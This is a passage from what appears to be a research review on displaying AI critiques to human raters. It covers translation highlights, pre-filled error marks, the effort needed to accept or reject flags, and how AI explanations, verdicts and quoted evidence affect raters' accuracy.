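To separate the two explanations, Sarti and colleagues took the edits of translators who had worked without highlights and projected each set of highlights onto them afterwards. They then calculated how much more likely an edit was inside the highlights than outside:

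P(edit | highlight) / P(edit | no highlight)

A ratio of 1 would mean that highlighted text was no more likely to be edited than the rest. If the ratio is well above 1 even for translators who never saw the highlights, the highlights mark places that translators would have changed anyway. The table compares these projected ratios with those of translators who did see the highlights. The percentages for unmarked text follow from the published ratios.

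| Highlights | Marked and unmarked text edited by translators who saw them | Ratio | Marked and unmarked text edited by translators who did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, human | 37% and 8% | 4.6 | 18% and 3% | 6.0 |
| Italian, trained | 28% and 14% | 2.0 | 14% and 4% | 3.5 |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% and 11% | 2.3 | 11% and 4% | 2.8 |
| Dutch, human | 26% and 6% | 4.3 | 28% and 11% | 2.6 |
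| Dutch, trained | 24% and 7% | 3.4 | 28% and 12% | 2.3 |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% and 8% | 2.5 | 22% and 12% | 1.8 |

Randomly placed highlights gave projected ratios of 1.2 in Italian and 1.1 in Dutch. All the real highlights had higher ratios, so they did identify text that translators tended to change without prompting.

The highlights also seem to have changed how translators edited. Italian translators who saw them edited the marked text about twice as often as those who didn't, but they also edited far more of the unmarked text. They may have become more willing to make changes everywhere. Dutch translators edited the marked text at about the same rate whether or not they saw the highlights. Those who saw them edited less of the unmarked text, which could mean they neglected it.

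This method compares different people, so some of these differences may have existed before anyone saw a highlight. Sarti and colleagues report that the contrast between the languages was consistent across their translators and suggest that culture may play a role, but each group had only three people. An edit also doesn't prove there was an error, since translators sometimes change acceptable wording.

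Researchers could apply the same technique to AI critiques by comparing how often raters with and without the critic's flags report a flaw in the places it flagged. A large gap would show that the flags changed what people reported, and researchers could then use planted flaws to check whether the additional reports were right.

### Marking both sides of a mismatch

Many flaws are mismatches between an output and its source, and a display can mark them in both texts. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) presents a way to do this for translations. A program pairs up corresponding phrases in the two languages and deletes one pair at a time. If a model that compares meanings then scores the remaining sentences as more similar, the deleted pair probably contained a difference. The program highlights the pair whose deletion increases similarity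 the most, favoring short phrases, and repeats the process to find others.

The researchers tested these highlights on bilingual crowd workers who judged English translations of Portuguese texts. Of the 50 translations, 30 had no critical error. Ten had errors from an existing test set, such as invented or untranslated content. In the other ten, the researchers had reversed the meaning by changing a word or two, such as "benefits" to "harms".

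Workers with highlights found more of the critical errors. The improvement was clearest for reversed meanings and not statistically significant for the other errors. Without highlights, workers often overlooked the reversals, whereas they usually noticed the other errors but sometimes rated them as minor. Precision did not improve significantly. Some workers complained about false flags, and some worried that relying on the highlights would make them miss errors elsewhere.

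In a second experiment, people looked for subtler differences between English sentences and their French or Spanish translations. Both precision and recall improved, although the researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.1).

These results are more encouraging than those from the professional translators, possibly because a highlighted pair shows people what to compare. But the crowd workers were less experienced and judged short texts, so they may have had more room to improve. Neither study compared paired highlights with highlights on the translation alone.

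Newer methods could bring paired marks to summaries. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a summary has a law covering employers with "twenty" or more employees, where the source has "four to fifteen". The method marks "twenty" and links it to "four to fifteen" in the source. People who checked these links judged them good, but this does not show whether the links would help raters find more errors.

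Marks are of little use to someone who can't interpret the marked text. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of health information were safe to share. They decided first without help and then with one of four kinds:

| Help | Correct decisions with help |
|---|---|
| Error highlights on the Spanish text | 64.7% |
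| Written explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% |
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% |

Highlights were the only kind that did not significantly improve accuracy, and people found them the most mentally demanding. Different models produced the highlights and the explanations and may have found different errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the display. It is still relevant to raters who work outside their expertise, because someone who doesn't know a programming language may learn as little from a highlighted line of code as these people did from a highlighted Spanish phrase.

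### Marks on unsupported claims

Several studies have colored parts of chatbot answers to show which claims to trust. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people preferred a version in which every phrase was colored by how factual it was. Those who had at first thought a faulty answer was accurate trusted the model less after seeing the colors. However, the researchers had written the answer and assigned the scores by hand, so the marks were more dependable than a real critic's would be.

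Less dependable marks can make people too suspicious. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. If raters responded the same way, they would catch more bad outputs but also mark down more good ones.

Highlights that mark support can have the opposite effect. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a model highlighted the facts from a question that it used in its answer. The highlights helped people under time pressure recognize correct answers faster and more accurately, but when the answer was wrong, they tended to convince people that it was right. A well-marked argument can look carefully checked even if its conclusion does not follow. If a tool uses color for both evidence and flaws, raters need to be able to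 tell the two apart at a glance.

### Flaws that have no location

Omissions, like the closed top floor in the museum example, can't be colored because the missing words aren't in the text. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, many critiques were about missing content. One critique was that an answer about a girl named Yafa should have mentioned that she ran upstairs to get her father's gloves. Some answers were blank even though the passage contained the information, so there was no text to mark. For such flaws, a display limited to colored spans would have lost much of the list's benefit.

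The translators' results may show the same weakness. In the sample that Sarti and colleagues had checked, the machine translations contained six omissions across the two languages. After editing, there were two omissions without highlights, four with human highlights, seven with uncertainty highlights and nine with trained highlights. These numbers are too small to show that highlights caused translators to overlook omissions, but they clearly did not help with them.

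To show an omission, the tool can highlight the omitted passage in the source, as the paired highlights do when a phrase has no counterpart in the translation. It can also put a "missing" marker where the content should have been, or at the end of the text if there is no obvious place. The marker needs a comment to explain what is missing. If the source is long or there isn't one, a list entry is simpler.

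Other flaws are spread across several places in the text. An essay may present its arguments in a confusing order even though every sentence is fine, and coloring the whole essay wouldn't show the rater what is wrong. In code, a function may open a file near the top and return eighty lines later without closing it. Neither line is wrong by itself, so a rater could think a mark on either one is a mistake. A comment in a list can explain how the two lines are connected and link to both.

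## Should AI flags be filled in as the rater's draft?

Pre-filling saves raters the work of copying correct flags, but also lets false flags through whenever a rater doesn't check them. Most of the evidence comes from translation, where raters who started from pre-filled marks agreed with each other much more and probably gave slightly better ratings, but saved little time. No published experiment appears to have compared pre-filled flags with the alternatives using the same AI critiques, so the choice of default must also rely on tests of AI-suggested labels, numbers and edits.

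### What happens to a flag that nobody checks

A rating tool can offer each AI flag for the rater to adopt, pre-fill it for the rater to remove, or require the rater to accept or reject it before moving on. A rater who checks every flag carefully should reach the same result with all three designs, so the differences come from flags the rater skips or barely reads.

Suppose a critic raises 40 correct flags and 20 false ones. A hurried rater checks half of each kind, judges those correctly, and doesn't think about the rest.

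| Default | Correct flags that count (of 40) | False flags that count (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater must adopt the flag | 20 | 0 |
| Rater must remove the flag | 40 | 10 |
| Rater must choose, and clicks "accept" on unchecked flags | 40 | 10 |
| Rater must choose, and clicks "reject" on unchecked flags | 20 | 0 |

Making raters accept or reject each flag stops them from ignoring it, but they can still click without reading. Their answers therefore depend on which button is easier to press. If "reject" opens a text box and "accept" doesn't, the forced choice will work much like a pre-filled form.

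People seem to treat what is already on the page as settled. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, some participants saw no explicit choice about suggestions that appeared automatically in the editor. One said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default."

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* comes closest to directly comparing suggestions that are offered with suggestions that are pre-filled. People decided which themes applied to quotes from community conversations. Some saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a line of text below the quote and had to find and select the labels themselves. For others, the tool highlighted the suggested labels in the answer form. Five people labeled each quote.

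Without suggestions, all five people chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the share was between 28% and 38%, and it was highest when the form highlighted the labels. Highlighting was also faster than the line of text, at 66 seconds per quote compared with 78. People without suggestions took 54 seconds, but they had one fewer question to answer. Because the labels were subjective, the experiment can't show whether people were right to agree with the AI more often.

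### Pre-filled error marks in translation

Zouhar and colleagues tested pre-filling on English-to-German translations. GEMBA, a tool that prompts GPT-4 to list translation errors, marked error spans in advance. Professional translators corrected the marks and then scored each translation from 0 to 100, without a suggested score from the AI. The researchers preferred a tool that marks too much over one that marks too little because they expected translators to delete a false flag faster than they could search a whole translation for a missed error.

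| Measure | Without AI | With pre-filled marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per segment (about 18 words) | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Planted errors that annotators marked | 56% | 71% |
| Planted errors that lowered the score | 86% | 76% |

The time per marked error overstates the method's benefit. The AI had already placed 1.51 marks per segment before the translators began, and dividing the time by all the marks credits translators with those they left in place. A translator who spent five seconds on each segment and changed nothing would average about three seconds per error. The time per segment is a fairer measure, and it fell by only 10%. The 71 seconds per error must also have been averaged in a different way, because 58 seconds per segment divided by 0.45 errors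 per segment is 129.

The two columns also describe different kinds of people. The figures without AI match those of the first group in *Error Span Annotation*, eight bilingual annotators. A second unassisted group in that study, ten translators, marked 1.00 errors per segment, while experts who had annotated the same translations for an earlier project marked 3.37. The choice of annotators can therefore matter as much as whether the form is pre-filled.

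The lower average score is hard to interpret for the same reason. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the marks drew attention to a translation's errors. The lower scores would be an improvement if unassisted annotators had been too generous, but a bias if many of the marks were false or trivial.

The planted errors, which the AI left unmarked, were nonsense, such as "squirrels are never" in place of the last words of a sentence. Translators with pre-filled marks still noticed them more often than the unassisted group did, which is evidence against the worry that people only confirm what the AI has marked. However, another unassisted group in *Error Span Annotation*, professionals using a more detailed method, marked 76% of the planted errors. Nonsense is also easier to notice than a subtle change of meaning.

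However, annotators with pre-filled marks scored the corrupted translation below the intact one less often, although each annotator saw both. One possible reason is that the intact translation already had more marks on it (2.19 on average, compared with 0.85 without AI) and had lost points for them. For a developer who uses only the final score, this result matters more than the number of errors marked.

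The planted errors also reduced translators' trust in the AI. Translators accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after. Apparently they noticed that the AI had missed something obvious and became more skeptical of its other marks. Those marks had no answer key, so it is unclear whether the translators were rejecting more false flags or more correct ones. They made about as many edits at the end of the job as at the beginning, so they did not start accepting everything as the job went on.

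Translators marked no errors in almost nine out of ten segments where the AI had marked none. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI missed few errors. But *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that a GPT-4o version of GEMBA and another automatic detector covered only 33–44% of the errors that highly skilled translators marked. Translators may have overlooked errors in some of the unmarked segments partly because the AI had marked none.

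### What raters keep and what they delete

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had 18 professional translators review error marks on translated news. The marks came from the rater's own earlier work, another rater, or one of two AI systems, GEMBA and a version of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro trained for the task. Raters could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. The researchers didn't tell them where the marks came from.

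In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Chinese–English and the second for English–German.

| What raters did | With their own marks | With another rater's marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81.3% / 83.4% | 61.9% / 67.3% | 48.0% / 47.5% |
| Changed | 7.8% / 6.4% | 12.8% / 11.7% | 23.3% / 27.6% |
| Deleted | 10.9% / 10.2% | 25.3% / 20.9% | 28.7% / 24.9% |
| New marks added per 100 existing marks | 30 / 41 | 59 / 55 | 174 / 202 |

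Raters changed or deleted almost a fifth of their own marks, so some of the disagreement with the AI is ordinary inconsistency. They deleted only slightly more of the AI's marks than of another person's, but changed about twice as many.

Raters also added far more marks to the AI's than to anyone else's, partly because the AI systems had marked fewer errors to begin with. People working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many. Judging from the percentages, raters who started from AI marks ended up with about as many marked errors as raters who started with a blank form. So pre-filling did not inflate the number of flags in this study, though it may have in the study by Zouhar and colleagues.

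To test whether raters would delete false flags, the researchers planted some in one document per language pair. They picked random spans of one or two words that none of three earlier raters had marked, labeled them as major errors, and mixed them with a human rater's marks. A careful reviewer should have deleted nearly all of the planted flags.

| Planted false flags | Chinese–English | English–German |
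|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed, for example in severity | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept unchanged | 12.8% | 24.8% |

Raters left between 18% and 29% of the false flags in the form, including those they changed. Individual raters varied widely. The median rater kept 8.8% unchanged in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, while one English–German rater kept 78.8%. A few raters who hardly review the flags can therefore account for many of the false ones that remain, and planting false flags is an easy way to find these raters.

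An AI's own false flags may be harder to reject than these planted ones, because a critic usually flags something that at least looks odd, while the planted spans were random. But the raters may have trusted the planted marks more because most of the surrounding marks came from a colleague.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. To make answering "incorrect" more work for half of the participants, they required them to enter the right figure as well. The other half only had to click "incorrect".

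As expected, participants who had to enter a corrected figure rejected fewer suggestions. They let more wrong figures stand but also rejected fewer correct ones. These effects roughly canceled out, with accuracy at 68% when a correction was required and 66% when it wasn't. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent.

The extra work therefore changed which mistakes people made without making them less accurate overall. One table may help explain this. Its suggested figure was correct, but only 21% of participants recognized that, because it required knowing an accounting rule. Having to type in a different figure could have stopped some people from wrongly changing it. The same extra work would do more harm if raters rarely reject correct flags.

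Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that accepting and rejecting take the judges equal effort. For AI critiques, this would mean asking raters to justify rejecting a flag only if accepting one takes a similar amount of work.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested what happens when accepting and rejecting a suggestion both take more work. Students in a data science course wrote short proposals and received eight AI suggestions for improving them. Four were sound and four had a deliberate flaw, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. All the students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and half also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

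| Measure | Accept or reject | Accept or reject with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons helped students reject bad suggestions. They also rejected slightly more good ones, but that increase was not statistically significant. Deciding on each suggestion separately, without writing reasons, made little difference: 31% of students who did this accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% in a third group who could accept them all with one click.

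Giving reasons helped, but it took longer. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them. Many reasons were shallow, such as "it's reasonable", and some students pasted the same phrase for every flawed suggestion. The students were also revising their own work rather than grading someone else's. Still, the contrast with Beck and colleagues suggests that requiring effort for both answers makes people more careful, while requiring it for only one biases them.

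Participants' attitudes toward AI and automation mattered more than the experimental conditions in the study by Beck and colleagues. About 1,200 participants had answered questions on the subject a week earlier. Those with more negative attitudes were more accurate and let fewer wrong figures stand, although they also rejected more correct ones. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making raters more skeptical would help. It does mean two groups of raters can give different results with the same display.

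A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. However, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that putting money at stake made participants more likely to override AI advice and improved their accuracy. Payment might therefore help in some tasks, but it doesn't reliably correct for a default that encourages the wrong behavior.

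Beck and colleagues also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and found no effect on how people handled the next seven. Zouhar and colleagues saw trust drop right after an obvious mistake. Beck's result suggests that this drop may be short-lived, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

### Comments that start outside the answer

FeedbackWriter, the grading tool described in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, fills in the AI's judgments but not its comments. For each rubric item, GPT-4o judges whether a student's essay satisfies it and drafts a comment. The judgment is already set when the teaching assistant opens the essay, and the assistant can reverse it with one click. The designers left the comment box empty to discourage over-reliance, so the assistant has to click to insert the AI's draft or a stock comment from earlier semesters.

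The researchers tested the tool in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Each teaching assistant graded one assignment with AI suggestions and another without. With suggestions, they wrote more comments on each first draft, about 11 instead of 7 on the first assignment and 15 instead of 8 on the second. Grading took about as long with the suggestions as without them.

Assistants kept 88.7% of the pre-set judgments but inserted only 3,141 AI-drafted comments for almost 25,000 rubric items, or about 13%. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the default alone, because assistants needed a judgment on every item to calculate the grade, while many items, especially those a student had satisfied, needed no comment. Still, it shows how selective people can be when a suggestion is left out unless they add it. They often edited the comments they inserted, for example to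 add a hint or to say which passage the student should revise.

The assistants said they formed their own view of each item before looking at the AI's, and they corrected 11.3% of its judgments. An expert who graded 60 of the essays disagreed with the same AI method on 15.4% of items. If the two figures are comparable, the assistants left some wrong judgments uncorrected. The expert and the assistants may also have interpreted the rubric differently.

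Students who received the AI-assisted comments wrote better revisions, by about five percentage points, or half a standard deviation. However, the researchers scored the essays with the same AI method that had produced the suggestions. Students who followed a comment about a missing rubric item were bound to score higher when the AI checked for that item. The expert agreed with 84.6% of the AI's judgments, which makes the result more credible but doesn't remove the circularity. Scores on a later knowledge test did not differ.

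The trial compared this tool with a version that had no AI suggestions, so it supports offering comments over giving no help but doesn't show whether pre-filled comments would have worked better or worse. Several assistants liked that the tool adopted nothing by default. They also preferred an AI that was too strict, because they found it easier to dismiss an unjustified objection than to find a mistake the AI had missed. The study by Zouhar and colleagues used heavy marking for the same reason, but here an unjustified comment disappeared if the assistant ignored it.

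### Better ratings or only more similar ones?

Pre-filled marks make raters agree more. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the correlation between two annotators' scores for the same translations rose from 0.38 to 0.53. The correlation between scores calculated from the marked errors rose from 0.33 to 0.67, and the researchers acknowledge that the shared marks caused this. They see the first increase as a sign of quality because the annotators chose those scores themselves, but the AI's marks may have swayed those scores too.

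Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method can reliably repeat its own mistakes. The researchers checked how well a small sample of translations reproduced each method's own ranking of the competing systems. With ten segments per system, the AI's marks without any human were the most consistent, matching that ranking on 86% of system pairs, compared with 84% for assisted scores and 82% for unassisted scores.

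Shared mistakes are especially worrying when the critic is related to one of the systems under test. Both GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, and the translators who corrected its marks ranked GPT-4's translations first. The ranking may be right, but the researchers regard the overlap as a weakness and suggest using different models for translation and critique.

A fairer test compares assisted raters with people who never saw the AI's marks. Zouhar and colleagues found that scores for individual segments matched those of independent experts somewhat better with pre-filled marks than without, while rankings of whole systems matched about equally well. Riley and colleagues made a similar comparison, using as their standard human marks that a person had reviewed a second time without AI. The table gives the range across two versions of this standard, one reviewed by the original rater and one by another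 rater.

| Agreement with reviewed human marks (0 to 1) | From scratch | Starting from AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text, Chinese–English | 0.33–0.34 | 0.34–0.38 |
| Marked text, English–German | 0.37–0.38 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Which translation is better, Chinese–English | 0.53 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Which translation is better, English–German | 0.58–0.60 | 0.63 |

This is the best evidence that pre-filling can improve ratings, because shared AI marks can't explain the increase. But the gains are modest, and almost absent in some of the Chinese–English comparisons. The people who reviewed the AI's marks had already rated the same translations from scratch, so a second reading may account for some of the improvement. Raters who reviewed their own marks, without any AI, also improved. Familiarity with the translations could also have contributed to the time saved, which was 12% for Chinese–English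 and 2% for English–German.

Whether a default that increases acceptance is worth having depends on how good the critic is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who makes a yes-or-no judgment, sees an AI's answer and may switch to it:

accuracy = h·a + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)·a·H

Here h is the person's accuracy without the AI, and a is the AI's accuracy. H is how often a person who is wrong adopts a correct answer from the AI, and F is how often a person who is right adopts a wrong one. The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person is right and rejects the AI's wrong answer, and where the person is wrong but adopts the AI's correct answer.

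If pre-filling raises both H and F by the same amount, d, the formula gives a change in accuracy of d(a − h). Pre-filling therefore helps if the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts if it is less accurate. The effect is small when the two are close in accuracy. For example, if people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, raising both rates by ten percentage points raises accuracy by only one point. To do better, a display has to raise H more than F, which means helping raters tell correct flags from false ones.

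For flags, the AI's accuracy in this formula is its precision, because a flag is correct only if the flagged place has a flaw. Before pre-filling, a designer could have unassisted raters judge the same places and compare their accuracy with the critic's precision. This comparison treats a missed flaw and an accepted false flag as equally bad. But a team that reviews safety-critical code may tolerate several false flags to catch one more bug. CriticGPT's pre-filled comments produced roughly that tradeoff, making reviews more comprehensive but adding false flags and nitpicks.

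If the critic's precision is unknown or lower than the raters' own accuracy, it is safer to show flags separately from the rater's answer, because a false flag then does no harm if the rater ignores it. Requiring the rater to accept or reject each flag suits a short list of serious flags, if accepting and rejecting take equal effort. It also records which flags the rater rejected, whereas an untouched pre-filled flag looks the same whether or not the rater checked it.

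Designers can also show the flags only after raters have recorded their own answers. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this to avoid anchoring when annotators labeled texts for clues about the speaker. The model's answers still revealed some examples that people had overlooked. This takes longer than correcting a draft, but it preserves an independent judgment for every item, which researchers can later use to check whether the flags improved the ratings.

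## Do raters judge better with reasons, evidence or a bare flag?

Evidence that raters can check, such as quotations from a source, seems safer than an AI's own arguments. In the most detailed experiment, on fact-checking, only selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Showing the AI's reasoning along with its verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and misled them most when it was wrong. However, the benefit of quotations disappeared once raters had more practice. Few studies have compared a bare flag with the same flag plus a reason, and most of the evidence comes from tasks that only resemble judging critiques.

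### Why a reason might help or mislead

Suppose a critic flags "every day" in the museum summary and adds that the museum is closed on Mondays. The rater now knows what to look for in the notice, finds "Open Tuesday to Sunday", and accepts the flag.

A reason can guide a rater's checking, but it can also replace it. Suppose the critic instead flags "10:00 to 17:00" and explains that a museum with last entry at 16:15 normally closes at 16:45. The flag is false because the notice gives 17:00, but the explanation sounds like inside knowledge, so a hurried rater might accept it without looking at the notice. If the critic had given no reason, the same rater would have had to look.

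### A bare flag against a flag with a reason

The closest comparison comes from content moderation. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat decide whether posts broke the platform's rules. The tool introduced every post as reported for possible harm, which amounts to a bare flag. Each moderator judged 800 posts in each of three displays:

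- **No reason:** the post alone.
- **General reason:** the post and the rule it had supposedly broken.
- **Specific reason:** the post with the relevant words marked and labeled, for example as the group under attack or as a dehumanizing comparison.

The general reason did not affect speed, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt. The specific reason saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Neither kind significantly changed accuracy, even on posts where the researchers had deliberately attached a wrong reason.

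These moderators knew the rules well, which may be why wrong reasons didn't mislead them. The reasons came from human annotators because the best available model was too unreliable. The specific reasons also included marks showing moderators where to look, and those marks alone might have saved the time. Still, the result suggests that a general critique such as "This summary is inaccurate" adds little to a flag, while a specific one such as "The notice says Tuesday to Sunday" might add more.

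People without such training are easier to sway. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,400 people recruited online to rate the hatefulness of tweets from 1 to 5. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had written arguments for both possible labels of each tweet. Tweets that were not hateful scored 3.16 on average without an explanation, 3.64 when people read an argument that they were hateful, and 2.73 when people read an argument that they were not. The group without explanations didn't see a label either, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the argument rather than the label.

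### Nine displays of the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues separated the parts of an AI's help more thoroughly. Their assistant, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked single sentences from chatbot answers. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote a short argument about each claim, and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. A program made sure the quotations were word for word. Because the output always had the same structure, the researchers could show some parts and hide others.

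The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The researchers wanted people to rate these and the AI to handle the rest. The AI's verdict was right on 60.5% of them, while the majority vote of unassisted people in an earlier round was right on 71.3%. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then rated sentences. Nine groups each saw a different display, and one had no help. Every display warned that the AI's information could be misleading.

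The table shows which displays made raters significantly more or less accurate than raters without help. Displays with quotations also included the search results.

| Display | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Quotations | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Quotations and reasoning | More accurate | No clear effect |
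| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Verdict | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposed cases, each with quotations, reasoning and a verdict | No clear effect | No clear effect |

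Raters who saw quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues report the accuracy of unassisted raters as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in others, and the lower figure fits their more detailed results. When the AI was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% without assistance to 79.3% with quotations. When the AI was wrong, accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

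Adding reasoning and a verdict to the quotations raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. But their overall accuracy with this display was 69.8%, which implies that they judged roughly 45% of cases correctly when the AI was wrong, far fewer than without help.

The verdict alone is the closest thing here to a bare flag. It helped when it was right and seemed to do some harm when it was wrong, though the harm was not statistically significant. Reasoning without a verdict also did no significant harm. The researchers conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when the AI also gives an argument or a confidence score.

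The confidence score did not protect raters from the AI's mistakes. On these sentences it was never above 62%, and the tool described even 65% as "low". Raters who saw the full display therefore knew the AI was unsure, but the display still made them less accurate when the AI's verdict was wrong.

The search results on their own did not help, although the quotations came from them. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the results. But these raters took the longest per sentence, so they may have read the results without finding what they needed. Raters were slower with each of the nine displays than with no help.

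Quotations may have been safe to show raters because, even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence, a rater who saw only the evidence could draw a better one.

The advantage of quotations is less certain than it may look in the table. Their overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, but if none of the nine displays had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that extreme. Quotations were significantly better than only two of the other displays, the opposed cases and the verdict with confidence. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with a bonus for accurate raters, those with quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

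### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unassisted raters got 74.1% right, slightly more than raters with quotations had in the earlier round. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

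This makes sense if practiced raters can find and judge evidence themselves. Following an AI that is right only 60% of the time would also lower their accuracy more. But people could take part in several of the later experiments, so some "unassisted" raters may have learned from the assistant beforehand.

The same change complicates one of the study's most promising results. Between the two rounds, the researchers combined the AI's ratings of confident cases with the majority ratings of human raters on uncertain ones. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the raters saw quotations, 89.3% when they had no help, and 87.7% for the AI alone. The raters with quotations worked later, and their group was open to people who had done the task before, so practice could explain part of the gain.

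For a company that employs raters for months, the practice effect may matter more than the ranking of displays. If the company tests displays on new raters, it could adopt help that soon becomes useless or harmful.

The results also don't transfer directly to critiques. The assistant judged whether a sentence was accurate and could conclude that nothing was wrong, whereas an AI writing a critique argues only that there is a flaw. The study also used sentences on which the AI was unusually weak. Across all 1,918 sentences in the original set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unassisted people. Where the AI was more confident, some displays that included more of its conclusions did better than quotations. The study therefore supports hiding the AI's conclusions in doubtful cases, but not necessarily in every case.

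### Short explanations against source passages

An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar tradeoff. In its experiment, 80 participants judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and others saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) generated from the same paragraphs. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

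| Help | Human accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Human accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Explanations were an efficient help when ChatGPT was right, but when it was wrong, people would have done better with no help.

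People shown both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation took as long as people shown only the passages, and most said they had based their judgment on the passages. But where ChatGPT was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had not seen its explanation.

If *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the table implies that explanations beat passages when

87*a* + 35(1 − *a*) > 79*a* + 54(1 − *a*),

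or when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. The same calculation for Jain's quotations and the display that added reasoning and a verdict gives about 74%. These thresholds are rough, since Si and colleagues had only 16 people per condition and the estimate for Jain's study uses the implied 45%. For critiques, *a* would be the critic's precision, and both kinds of mistake count equally, as in the formula for pre-filled flags.

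The explanations in this experiment included ChatGPT's verdict but the passages did not, so the verdict may have caused some of the over-reliance. Jain's results make this more likely, because reasoning did significant harm in that study only when it came with a verdict.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people more likely to agree with AI answers, whether those answers were correct or incorrect. When the AI answer was wrong, people who saw an explanation answered correctly only 17.2% of the time. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

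People may sense that an explanation is wrong even when they follow it. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong AI labels misled crowd workers, but that the workers were less confident when they made these mistakes. Asking raters how sure they are could help identify judgments that need a second look.

Evidence can only help raters if they read it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw an AI's verdict, certainty and explanation, and could click to open two passages of evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three people opened none. Participants who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more and the evidence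 less. The instructions pointed out the passages for each claim, so raters in a hurry might open fewer.

### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided argument is too persuasive, a tool could show arguments on both sides. In a study by Si and colleagues, this raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation had been right. The problem was that ChatGPT could argue well for either side. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. One explanation put him third and the other fifth, both citing Wikipedia, and readers had no way to tell which was right.

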